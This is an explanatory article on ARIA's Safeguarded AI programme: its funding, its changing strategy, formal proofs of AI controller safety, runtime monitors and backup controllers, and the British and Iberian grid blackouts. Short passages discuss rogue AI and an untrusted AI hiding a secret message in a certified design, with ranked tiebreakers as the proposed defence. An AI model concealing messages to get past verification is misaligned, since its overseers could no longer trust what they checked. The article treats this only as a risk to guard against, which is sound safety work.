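# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and provably safe AI control of energy grids

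## What the Safeguarded AI programme is and how its plan has changed

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative science. Its researchers are building open-source software that would let large numbers of AI agents write programs, scientific models and control systems, and prove mathematically that the results are correct. The first applications under the current plan are eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, according to the programme's public page, *Safeguarded AI*, as it stood in late November 2026. ARIA still lists balancing electricity grids as a possible demonstration, but it has cancelled the funding call for the next stage of work on physical systems.

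Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of the system allows, whereas testing checks only some cases. In a cyber-physical system, such as a power grid or an aircraft on autopilot, software and physical processes act on each other. The controller is the program that decides what the system does next, such as how much power a battery should release over the next second. It may be a few lines of arithmetic or a neural network. Neural networks are much harder to verify because nobody can check one by reading it.

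ARIA gives individual Programme Directors a lot of power. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that they choose a goal, fund teams and cut whatever isn't working, usually during a three-year term that can be extended by two years. The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as "davidad", who designed the programme and led it for almost three years. The original plan was based on how he expected the race to build advanced AI to go, and his view has since changed.

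### The plan of 2024

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, set a single goal of convincingly demonstrating, in at least one narrow field, an AI tool or autonomous controller that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds. Grid balancing was the first candidate listed, ahead of supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Dalrymple wanted problems where the science is settled and the difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts", and where AI's unreliability already prevents its use.

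The programme had three strands, and Dalrymple aimed each at a particular kind of sceptic.

- The tooling strand was for people who think nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world. It would produce a language for describing the world and the safety requirement, and a program to check proofs.
- The machine-learning strand was for people who grant that much but think it would never pay to train an AI system that provably meets such a requirement. It would train a controller, in simulation, that came with a proof and still outperformed controllers without one.
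- The applications strand was for people who think nobody would use the result. It would end with an organisation running such a system in production.

ARIA earmarked £18 million for machine learning. Within tooling, it offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the software platform and its human interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. The applications strand started with nine research teams across the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

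Dalrymple justified this effort by arguing that the tests AI companies already run only sample a model's behaviour. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model, estimate how often the answers are unsafe, and release the model if the rate is low enough. Although a bad result is informative, a good one gives little confidence about prompts outside the set. Users also embed models in programs that call them repeatedly, which multiplies the untested situations. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke a model's worst behaviour, is more inventive, but it is slow and people cannot try everything.

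Dalrymple instead wanted to prove that, for *every* starting condition in a possibly infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most some small number. This claim is much stronger than any test can support, but it is about a mathematical description of the world, so its usefulness depends on how good that description is. Dalrymple used the term "gatekeeper" for the whole workflow, in which an AI system is deployed only after its proof has passed.

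### The two-player game

A safe grid controller does not by itself stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. Dalrymple's larger hope was that the demonstration would change what the leading developers believed. Dalrymple argued that rival developers could rationally agree to run powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if scientists came to agree that people could get useful work out of it this way, that this approach would yield defences against "rogue" AI (systems acting harmfully outside anyone's control) in under 15 years, and that it would meanwhile keep more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

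An appendix to the thesis puts this as a game between two players. Each chooses either safe designs or mainstream AI. A payoff of 0 means an AI catastrophe, which is equally bad for everyone, and 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out fine. These are the expected payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
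| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

In the bottom right cell, both players build mainstream AI, and there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, worth 0. Otherwise each has an even chance of winning the race, worth 1, or losing it, worth 0.1, for an average of 0.55. The chance of catastrophe halves that to about 0.28.

The top left cell takes one more step to calculate, because safe designs keep only 16.9% of AI's value for the first ten years and all of it after that. Dalrymple discounted the future at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate when he wrote. At that rate, about 59% of the total value comes after year ten, and 16.9% of the remaining 41% adds 7 points, which makes 66%. Catastrophe is very unlikely here (0.6%), and losing the race reduces the value very little, because Dalrymple assumed that whoever wins with a safe design will share the proceeds.

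If one player defects, the defector wins the race 95% of the time but still faces the even chance of catastrophe, which gives 0.475. The rare races that the safe player wins add about 0.03, which brings the defector's total to 0.51. The safe player gets 0.08.

So a player does best by matching its rival, staying safe if the rival is safe (0.66 against 0.51) and racing if the rival is racing (0.28 against 0.08). Both "all safe" and "all mainstream" are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. Both players prefer "all safe", but on these payoffs a player should choose safety only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. This need for trust helps explain why Dalrymple wanted the tooling to be open. He hoped that rivals would one day use it to check the proofs attached to one another's systems.

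The result rests on these assumptions:

- **Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.** Dalrymple chose this figure as the least confident one available, using a mathematical argument about ignorance. It is not an estimate from evidence.
- **Safe designs have a 0.6% chance.** This is a chosen value as well.
- **The delay is ten years,** during which safe designs keep 16.9% of the economic value.
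- **A player who races against a safe rival wins 95% of the time,** and whoever loses to mainstream AI keeps a tenth of the value even if nothing goes wrong.
- **The winner shares** if it used a safe design.

The result depends most on the catastrophe figure, which has the least support of these numbers. Once the risk from mainstream AI drops below about 34%, a player does better by defecting against a safe rival than by cooperating. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer mutual safety but neither has a reason to stick to it. By contrast, with the other numbers fixed, the 16.9% could fall to zero and "all safe" would stay stable for any delay under about 13 years, because most of the discounted value comes after the delay.

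According to a chart in Dalrymple's (2024) accessible edition of *Safeguarded AI*, developers at the time expected the safe route to take 30 years and keep 3% of the value. With those beliefs, they would prefer that everybody race. The programme aimed to move their perceptions to 13 years and 6%. At those values, the same formulas give 0.53 for mutual safety and 0.50 for defection. Cooperation is therefore only just stable, so the plan had little room for error even on its own terms.

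### The changes of 2025 and 2026

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. It had planned to give the whole £18 million to one non-profit organisation with strict security, because Dalrymple thought that the methods, if they worked, would also make AI easier to misuse. ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. Under its call for proposals, the winner would have worked from the beginning of 2026 until the programme's end in 2027.

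In November 2025, shortly before the application deadline, ARIA stopped the competition. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) from the previous twelve months had been better than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, supported this assessment. The skills that the £18 million was meant to create would probably develop without it. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed during a call.

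ARIA moved the money into tooling and broadened the tools' scope to cover software and hardware as well as the control of physical systems. Dalrymple's preferred candidate for a first demonstration became a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and other infrastructure depend on.

ARIA also cut back the applications strand in 2026. It dropped the second funding call for cyber-physical systems, which was to take projects beyond their first phase. It let existing projects run to their scheduled end and said it might extend a few of them. ARIA's stated reason was strategic. The demonstrations were supposed to establish a safer way of releasing powerful AI than an open chat interface, which made sense only while developers might still hold back their most dangerous models. ARIA concluded that progress had falsified that hypothesis. It did not report that anyone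 in the programme had proved a grid controller safe, or that doing so had turned out to be impossible, so the cancellation is weak evidence either way about whether it can be done.

By the end of April, Dalrymple had become the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start, had taken over as Programme Director. ARIA also got a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, in February 2026. Fisher had earlier led HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA that used formal verification to protect vehicles from hackers.

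In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann cited HACMS as the reason the new plan starts with cybersecurity. In HACMS, verified software components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, had withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, among them a manned helicopter. But the human effort of writing proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system, an obstacle Ammann is betting AI will remove.

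Ammann also dropped the diplomatic goal, saying that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and that the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. Dalrymple would later put this more strongly. The thesis still includes cyber-physical systems, as a goal for when the tools mature, and Ammann left open whether there would be another applications call in 2027. Tooling was fully funded by then. With the machine-learning strand gone, the programme has two strands left.

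ARIA wanted to move quickly because it believed AI was making software flaws far easier to find and exploit, while defenders still had to secure every entry point. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20 million for work in eight-week sprints. The call closed on 1 July 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, "blue teams", which build and verify software, could apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and a "red team" that would attack the results could apply for £2 million to £3 million.

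By mid-October ARIA had announced the eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A rolling call for more blue teams had a cut-off on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. In early December ARIA said on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it would soon confirm dates for the next cycle. The older theoretical work also continues. In September ARIA's *Funded projects* listed active teams at Oxford, York, Bristol, Birmingham and elsewhere, alongside several that had finished.

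It is unclear who is in charge of the programme. In mid-October, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed Ammann as Programme Director. In late November, the team list on that page had no Programme Director and did not include Ammann, and the page gave no explanation. Dalrymple was still listed as technical advisor. ARIA's founding chair, Matt Clifford, has resigned after an MP objected to a conflict of interest with Clifford's new job at the AI company Anthropic. Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*.

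### Why Dalrymple gave up on coordination

Dalrymple gave his own account in an August 2026 interview for *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed that somebody would develop a method for using AI safely and that international coordination would then make every player with enough computing power follow it. He still thinks such a method is technically possible, but he gave two reasons for abandoning the assumption about international coordination.

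One is China. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China was making a huge effort to do without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines makers of the most advanced chips depend on. Dalrymple said it hardly matters whether the effort succeeds, because China's leaders have grounds to believe it will, and that alone "completely ruins game theory". Dalrymple did not explain why, but the reasoning seems to be that a country that expects to catch up has less to gain from an agreement to slow down.

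The other reason is that people are less frightened. If everyone believed that the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more, he said, coordination would be easy, but perceived risk is lower than that and has been falling since about 2024. Many players now do better by racing, whatever the others do. Some would rather race than have everybody slow down.

This second reason closely fits the 2024 game. Dalrymple now puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from between 70% and 80% in 2022, because he thinks recent models have begun to acquire something like wisdom and commercial pressure favours well-behaved ones. He calls the evidence for this "radically empirical" and admits he cannot pass it on to anyone else.

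With Dalrymple's 5% risk in place of 50%, racing against a safe rival in the game yields 0.94, while mutual safety yields 0.66. The comparison is loose because his 5% covers several kinds of disaster, while the thesis's figure covers only accidents with mainstream AI. The China argument doesn't obviously fit the model, which has two identical players and doesn't represent one catching up with the other. A reader who accepts the 2024 game but thinks the risk is still high could therefore reject much of Dalrymple's conclusion. Dalrymple himself allows that a big enough warning shot could make a slowdown feasible again, though he thinks this is unlikely.

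He thinks the United States and China could still agree to keep the most capable models from the public and give access only to vetted organisations, because both could keep competing in military and economic uses.

His purpose for the tools has changed accordingly. He expects rogue AI to appear, but also a great deal of AI that is on humanity's side. He argues that the friendly systems could form a coalition against the rogue ones, but only if they can prove things to each other, so he now expects many users of the programme's software to be AI systems. They would use it to build reliable defences, starting with computer security, because he thinks cyberattack is the only kind of attack that defenders can fundamentally stop. Biological attack is harder to stop, and his example of a defence against it is a factory with a proof that it can make only protective masks.

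Dalrymple still wants the tools to eventually model power grids, along with supply chains, aerospace and drug manufacturing. In August that part of the work was almost entirely theory. A document of several hundred pages setting out the mathematics was due in September, and programmers had only begun work on Kolm, the database that will store and check the proofs. He expects useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme also ends.

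## How an AI controller could be proved safe

Safeguarded AI belongs to a wider family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined the family by three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
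- The verifier produces a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Even a very long test supports a weaker conclusion than a proof does. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly too optimistic, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one. The estimate also assumes that road conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and the estimate would then no longer apply.

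A proof about software alone covers every input, but it doesn't cover what the program's output does in the physical world. For example, engineers might prove that a battery's control program never requests more than 50 megawatts. To prove that these requests won't hurt anyone, they would also need a description of how the requests affect the battery, the cables and the people nearby.

### The world model

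A safety proof is only as reliable as its world model, so Dalrymple wanted teams of humans to audit the model. Modellers therefore have to write its assumptions in a form people can read. A neural network trained to imitate the environment wouldn't meet this requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues put such black-box simulators at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. A model reaches level 3 when human experts have fully audited it, even if AI wrote most of it. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law.

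Dalrymple thinks people could audit a model of something as large as a power grid because good scientific theories are short. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the best engineering solutions, and the proofs that they work, may be too complex to understand, but that these proofs can rest on assumptions the scientific community could just about check. Neural networks may still appear inside a proof. For instance, the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow are easy to write down but very hard to solve. If a neural network proposes a solution, a program can substitute it into the equations and measure the error.

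Dalrymple said the purpose of a world model is to settle whether someone can prove a claim, such as that the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%. Such a proof may exist even though nobody can predict the weather years ahead. Dalrymple said it is a common misunderstanding that a world model is a simulator that forecasts what will happen.

The model also has to deal with two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer with years of records can put probabilities on errors in a wind forecast, but there may be no defensible way to estimate the probability that a factory owner will switch on every machine at once. The second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. To handle it, Dalrymple and colleagues let the model give a set of probability distributions for each situation, and the guarantee must hold for every one of them. Suppose the risk of an accident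 is 0.001 if the factory starts up in stages and 0.004 if it starts all at once. Without a probability for the owner's choice, the verifier can prove only that the risk is at most 0.004. This lets modellers include people's behaviour without predicting it, but the more behaviour they allow for, the harder it becomes to prove anything useful.

A safety guarantee can also allow for mistakes in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% over a day.

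### The safety specification

In symbols, the guarantee that Dalrymple wanted is:

For every starting condition C in the family I, P(unsafe course of events, starting from C) ≤ p.

Dalrymple's requirement applies to every starting condition in the family I, so a low average failure rate is not enough. Suppose a controller works in 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely starting conditions and always fails in the remaining one. Its average failure rate is one in 10,000, and testers who tried 1,000 of the conditions would miss the problem 90% of the time. But the controller fails the requirement for any p below 1, because it is certain to fail from one condition. Someone could make the proof easy by leaving awkward conditions out of I, so humans have to audit I along with the rest of the specification.

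"Unsafe" also needs a definition. Dalrymple gave an example, which in simplified notation is:

P(there is a person v such that Harmed(v, AI) and not Harmed(v, nothing)) < 10⁻⁴

Harmed(v, AI) means that person v comes to harm with the AI in control, and Harmed(v, nothing) means that v comes to harm if the AI does nothing. The weather, equipment faults and other unknowns are the same in both cases. So there must be less than one chance in 10,000 that anyone comes to harm who would have been fine had the AI done nothing.

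The formula doesn't specify a time period, and a chance of one in 10,000 per hour adds up to a 58% chance over a year. It also doesn't distinguish between harming one person and harming a million.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The formula compares what happens under the controller with what would have happened had it done nothing, so it doesn't count harm the controller fails to prevent. For example, a power station might fail, and a controller in charge of large batteries might not release the power that would prevent a blackout. If a hospital patient dies as a result, the formula doesn't count the death, because the patient would also have died had the controller done nothing. A controller that never does anything passes automatically, because the two courses of events are identical and the probability in the formula is exactly zero.

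Dalrymple's workflow has separate criteria for success at the task, which could require the controller to maintain the power supply. But the safety formula would then leave out much of what people mean by a safe grid. Ammann kept the comparison with doing nothing as an example in the 2026 thesis.

An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a more flexible definition of harm. It scores each outcome from 0 to 1 and sets a default score for what people can normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better one. Suppose a working electricity supply scores 1, a blackout scores 0.1 and the default is 1. Letting the blackout happen now counts as harm, because releasing power would have kept the score at 1. But if someone sets the default at 0.1, on the grounds that a blackout is what happens without the controller,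 the same failure doesn't count as harm. A proof can't settle what a grid's customers are entitled to expect, so somebody has to decide. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition only as a starting point.

### Certificates

The AI that looks for the proof must supply a certificate, which is evidence that a small, simple program can check, so that nobody has to trust the AI. Similarly, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, no matter who found them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would have to understand that code, but not the controller or the proof.

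One standard proof certificate for controllers is the barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is below a threshold in every permitted starting state and above it in every unsafe state, and no single step can move the system from below the threshold to above it. By induction, the system never becomes unsafe.

When the system behaves partly at random, such a complete separation often can't be achieved. The probabilistic form uses a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average from one step to the next (a property that makes it a supermartingale). The starting value of V is then an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The proof treats the system as frozen from the moment it becomes unsafe. If that happens with probability q, those cases alone bring the average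 of V to at least q, and the average can't be higher than V's starting value.

Here is a small example. A store of energy holds k units and has no upper limit. Running empty is unsafe. Each minute, the store gains a unit with probability 2/3 or loses one with probability 1/3. Let V = (1/2)^k, so that an empty store has V = 1. Gaining a unit halves V and losing one doubles it, so on average a minute multiplies V by

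2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

V doesn't rise on average, so the probability of ever running empty is at most (1/2)^k. With 14 units this bound is one in 16,384, which is below 10⁻⁴, and it is lower still for a fuller store. That proves Dalrymple's statement for the family "at least 14 units" with p = 10⁻⁴.

The same certificate works if engineers know only that the chance of gaining a unit is at least 2/3, even if they can't say how likely each possible value is. It stops working if the real chance is 0.6. V then rises by an average of 10% a minute, and the true risk for a store with 14 units is about 0.34%, or 34 times the limit. A real battery also has a limited capacity, so given unlimited time, a long enough run of losses will empty it. A realistic guarantee would therefore have to cover a fixed period.

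V came from a good guess, which one line of algebra confirmed. Nobody can guess a certificate for a complicated neural controller, so researchers train a second neural network to act as one. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues introduced certificates of this type that cover both reaching a goal and avoiding danger, with a chosen probability and no time limit, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). Their method can train a controller from scratch, verify an existing one or adjust one that fails. They tested it on three reinforcement learning tasks, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

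According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a failed search for a barrier certificate for a nonlinear system permits no conclusion about the system's safety. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) states that a system is safe if and only if some barrier certificate exists. But a practical search covers only certain kinds of function, so it can miss a certificate that exists.

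Dalrymple also became less strict about what would count as a guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and requires at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level, a verifier produces a definite bound after a finite amount of computing. In the accessible edition of the thesis, Dalrymple opened the machine-learning strand to level 7, where the estimate is certain to be right only in the limit of infinite computing. ARIA cancelled the strand before anyone had to meet either standard.

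### From draft to deployment

The 2024 workflow fits these parts together as follows:

1. AI models draft the world model from scientific papers, data and conversations with scientists. Others turn discussions of risks and benefits into a draft specification.
2. Human experts review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
3. Developers use a powerful AI model to train a controller in simulation.
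4. An AI system searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
5. The proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. If the attempt turns up situations in which the controller fails, developers add these counterexamples to the training data and return to step 3.
6. The operator deploys the controller only once its certificate has passed.

In the energy example, a counterexample might be a range of charge levels at which the controller gains a unit only half the time. Further training would then concentrate on those levels.

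Dalrymple limited the AI used in the drafting steps to roughly human-level ability, but allowed the systems that train the controller and search for proofs to be far more capable. This makes sense because humans have to judge the drafts by reading them, whereas a simple program can check a proof no matter how capable the system that wrote it.

Even if its output has a valid certificate, an untrusted AI could have hidden something in it that the specification doesn't mention. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple gave the example of a secret message engraved on the design of a protective mask. He proposes adding perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature, until only one design is best, and making the AI prove that its answer is that design. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5% to 12% of GDP.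 This method requires much more than safety, and it seems poorly suited to neural controllers, since many slightly different networks would do the job about equally well.

### The runtime monitor and the backup controller

After deployment, a runtime monitor compares incoming measurements with the assumptions behind the proof. For the energy store, it would track how often the store gains a unit and raise an alarm if that frequency fell further below two thirds than chance could explain.

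Turning the controller off may be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. The system therefore needs a backup controller whose only purpose is to bring it to a safe state, and the backup must take over while that is still possible. Dalrymple pointed to a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which a fast verifier checks each action in advance and allows it only if the backup could still reach a safe state afterwards.

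For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from an obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The main controller proposes accelerating steadily to 22 metres per second over the next second. The car would then be 39 metres from the obstacle and need about 48 metres to stop, so the verifier rejects the action and the backup controller brakes immediately. If the main controller had proposed holding the car's speed for that second, the verifier would have just allowed it, because the car would have had 40 metres left and needed 40 to stop.

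The safety argument is by induction. At the start, the backup controller can bring the system to safety. Suppose it can still do so at some later moment. If the verifier shows that this will remain true after the main controller's next action, the action goes ahead. If the verifier can't show this in time, the backup takes over immediately, and the previous check has already shown that it can recover from there. The system stays safe in either case. The main controller can be any neural network, however opaque, because the argument doesn't depend on how it works, but the verifier must be fast enough to keep up with it.

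Dalrymple's version requires only that recovery be very likely, and the small remaining risks can add up. A controller that acts once a second acts about 31.5 million times a year. If the risks add, the risk of each action must stay below about three in a trillion to keep the yearly total below 10⁻⁴.

The backup's proof also relies on a world model, so its guarantee may fail when the monitor finds that the main model is wrong. In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues address this by proving less about the backup and assuming less about its surroundings. They also suggest approving a controller for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or the system moves to a safe mode. A shorter period is also easier to verify.

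### The tools in late 2026

ARIA asked its theory teams for a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. Dalrymple expected this document in September, but it is unclear whether it has come out.

Kolm is a proof database that should let huge numbers of AI agents build a proof together while it checks each addition. Its early code was on GitHub by August. Ammann wants Kolm to check each theorem as part of saving it, so that every stored theorem is true as long as the proof checker and its axioms are sound. In August, Dalrymple was still planning two links between Kolm and Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. One would let Lean users call on Kolm in the middle of a proof, and the other would let Kolm accept theorems that Lean has already checked.

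Engineers also need a way to combine proofs about the parts of a large system. Ten components with 100 states each have 10²⁰ possible combinations of states, but only 1,000 states to check if engineers examine each component separately. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, addresses this problem. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that a component stays safe as long as its inputs meet some assumption, and that its outputs meet some guarantee while it is safe. They then check that the guarantees imply the assumptions wherever components connect. For example, if a battery is safe for any request up to 50 megawatts and the dispatch program never requests more than 40, their connection passes the check.

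Capucci and Myers give general rules for when a system built from certified parts is itself certified. These rules cover step-by-step machines, random processes and systems of differential equations. Another rule transfers a certificate from a simplified model to the detailed system it represents, if the simplification is faithful in a precise sense. The paper contains only the abstract algebra and leaves practical tools to later work.

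Other researchers are closer to having working software. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language that connects two kinds of existing tool. A specialised solver verifies a property of the neural network, and a proof assistant such as Agda uses that property in a proof about the whole physical system. The researchers knew of only one earlier attempt to verify such systems in this way.

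*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with surroundings that change after deployment. When a new obstacle makes more states unsafe, the method keeps the old barrier certificate wherever it still applies and repairs it only in the affected region. Engineers can repeat this for each new obstacle instead of redoing the whole proof.

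## What a safety proof would mean for an electricity grid

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce what customers use at every moment. When supply matches demand, Britain's alternating current runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. The frequency falls when supply is too low and rises when it is too high. Grid balancing means keeping supply and demand equal so that the frequency stays within limits.

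Generators plan their output to follow expected demand, and the system operator corrects any remaining imbalance. To handle sudden failures, the operator pays power stations, batteries and some large customers to react automatically when the frequency moves, which is called frequency response. According to National Grid ESO's *Interim Report into the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection (LFDD)* (2019), operators hold enough response to cover the loss of the largest single generator or import cable, which should keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. If more than that fails and the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, relays start cutting customers off, in up to nine stages, to save the rest of the system.

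### The case for AI

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argued that the present way of balancing the grid is expensive. Britain spends over £3 billion a year on it. Operators often keep gas plants running when wind and sunshine are plentiful, because gas is more predictable, which wastes renewable power. According to Dalrymple, operators leave a wide margin because they can't see in detail how close they are to a blackout. If they knew exactly which failures the grid would survive, they could hold less in reserve. AI would save only part of the £3 billion, but saving a tenth would be worth £300 million a year.

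In the August 2024 call for applications, Dalrymple gave seven criteria for a first demonstration, and the grid meets most of them easily. Its basic physics is well understood, and researchers can start with a toy network and work up to a national one. Operators already have software to compare a new controller with, and that software could be improved. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Priya Donti, who studies machine learning for power grids at MIT, explained that the optimisation problems are so demanding that operators use approximations, which are often wrong. Dalrymple also asked that the system not be chaotic and that biased data not be a problem. Donti said trust is so important for grids because people can usually correct a chatbot's slightly wrong answer in their heads, but an error of the same size in running a grid can cause a large blackout.

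Dalrymple's other candidates included railways, buses, drug factories, medical devices, aircraft, robots, chemical plants and water systems. Dalrymple also listed planning and prediction tasks, such as epidemiology, climate forecasting, construction scheduling and personalised teaching.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Heavy turbines and generators spin in step with the grid. When supply suddenly falls short by L gigawatts (GW), these machines make up the difference from their stored rotational energy, E, measured in GW-seconds, and slow down. Rotational energy depends on the square of the speed, so losing 1% of the energy lowers the frequency by about 0.5%. The frequency therefore falls at

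50 × L / (2E) Hz per second.

Suppose E is 100 and batteries can replace 1 GW one second after a failure. An engineer could prove this theorem: if E is at least 100, no more than 1 GW fails, and the batteries deliver in full and on time, the frequency stays above 49.5 Hz. This is what happens when the assumptions hold and when they don't:

| Supply lost | Batteries deliver | Stored energy E | Result |
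|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1 GW | 100 | Frequency stops at 49.75 Hz |
| 2 GW | 1 GW | 100 | Frequency passes 49.5 Hz after one second and keeps falling |
| 1 GW | 0.83 GW | 100 | Frequency passes 49.5 Hz after about seven seconds |
| 1 GW | 1 GW | 50 | Frequency stops at exactly 49.5 Hz |

With a 2 GW loss, the frequency drops by half a hertz before the batteries act. Supply is still 1 GW short after they do, so the frequency keeps falling at 0.25 Hz per second. The theorem remains true because it covers only losses of up to 1 GW. On a real grid, slower reserves would also help, and the fall would be more gradual.

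If a neural network decided how much power each battery releases, the proof would also have to show that the network always orders enough. This is the difficult part, which the certificates described earlier would address. Even with a better network, someone would still have to get the assumptions about L, E and the batteries right.

### Britain, 9 August 2019

Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52. Protection equipment cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, as it should. Within seconds, though, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts (MW) of output and the Little Barford gas power station began to fail, losing all of its 641 MW over the next 90 seconds. About 500 MW of small generators on local networks also shut down, some of them because the falling frequency set off their protection.

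National Grid ESO was holding 1,000 MW of response, but the grid lost at least 2,000 MW of generation in total, according to E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), the review by a committee of government, the regulator and industry. The frequency dropped to 49.1 Hz in about 15 seconds, started to recover, and then sank to 48.8 Hz as more generation failed. Relays cut off over a million customers, and all of them had power again within 45 minutes.

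This is very close to the second row of the table. The grid would have been just as short of power under a controller with a perfect proof of safety for losses of up to 1,000 MW.

Other assumptions failed too. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that providers of primary response, the quickest kind, delivered 17% less than they should have, according to Current±'s *Blackout investigation*. Ofgem didn't think full delivery would have prevented the power cuts, but in the table a shortfall of that size would by itself break the guarantee. The example also treats the loss, L, as a fixed number, but the small generators shut down because the frequency was falling, so the loss depended on the frequency.

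One of Ofgem's findings suggests that a model could have included this event. The regulator noted that a fault on another line at the same time could have led to the loss of up to 1,600 MW once small generators had tripped, Utility Week reported. So the 1,000 MW assumption was too low even for some single faults, and an auditor who counted the small generators might have noticed this beforehand. Writing a formal world model would have forced someone to state the number, but it wouldn't have settled how much reserve to buy. Covering 2,000 MW costs more than covering 1,000 MW, and E3C asked for a review of the costs and benefits.

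### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout is a harder test because it wasn't mainly a problem of balancing supply and demand. It was the worst blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by a 49-member panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment on them without doing useful work. A local surplus raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while most customers' equipment absorbs it. Conventional power stations can adjust how much they absorb, but Spanish rules made wind and solar plants keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so those plants didn't respond to changes in voltage.

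About half an hour before the blackout, power began to oscillate across the Iberian grid. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) traces the first episode to faulty controls at a solar plant. Operators calmed the oscillations by reconnecting ten high-voltage lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces one second after that. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed the surplus, but staff switched them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

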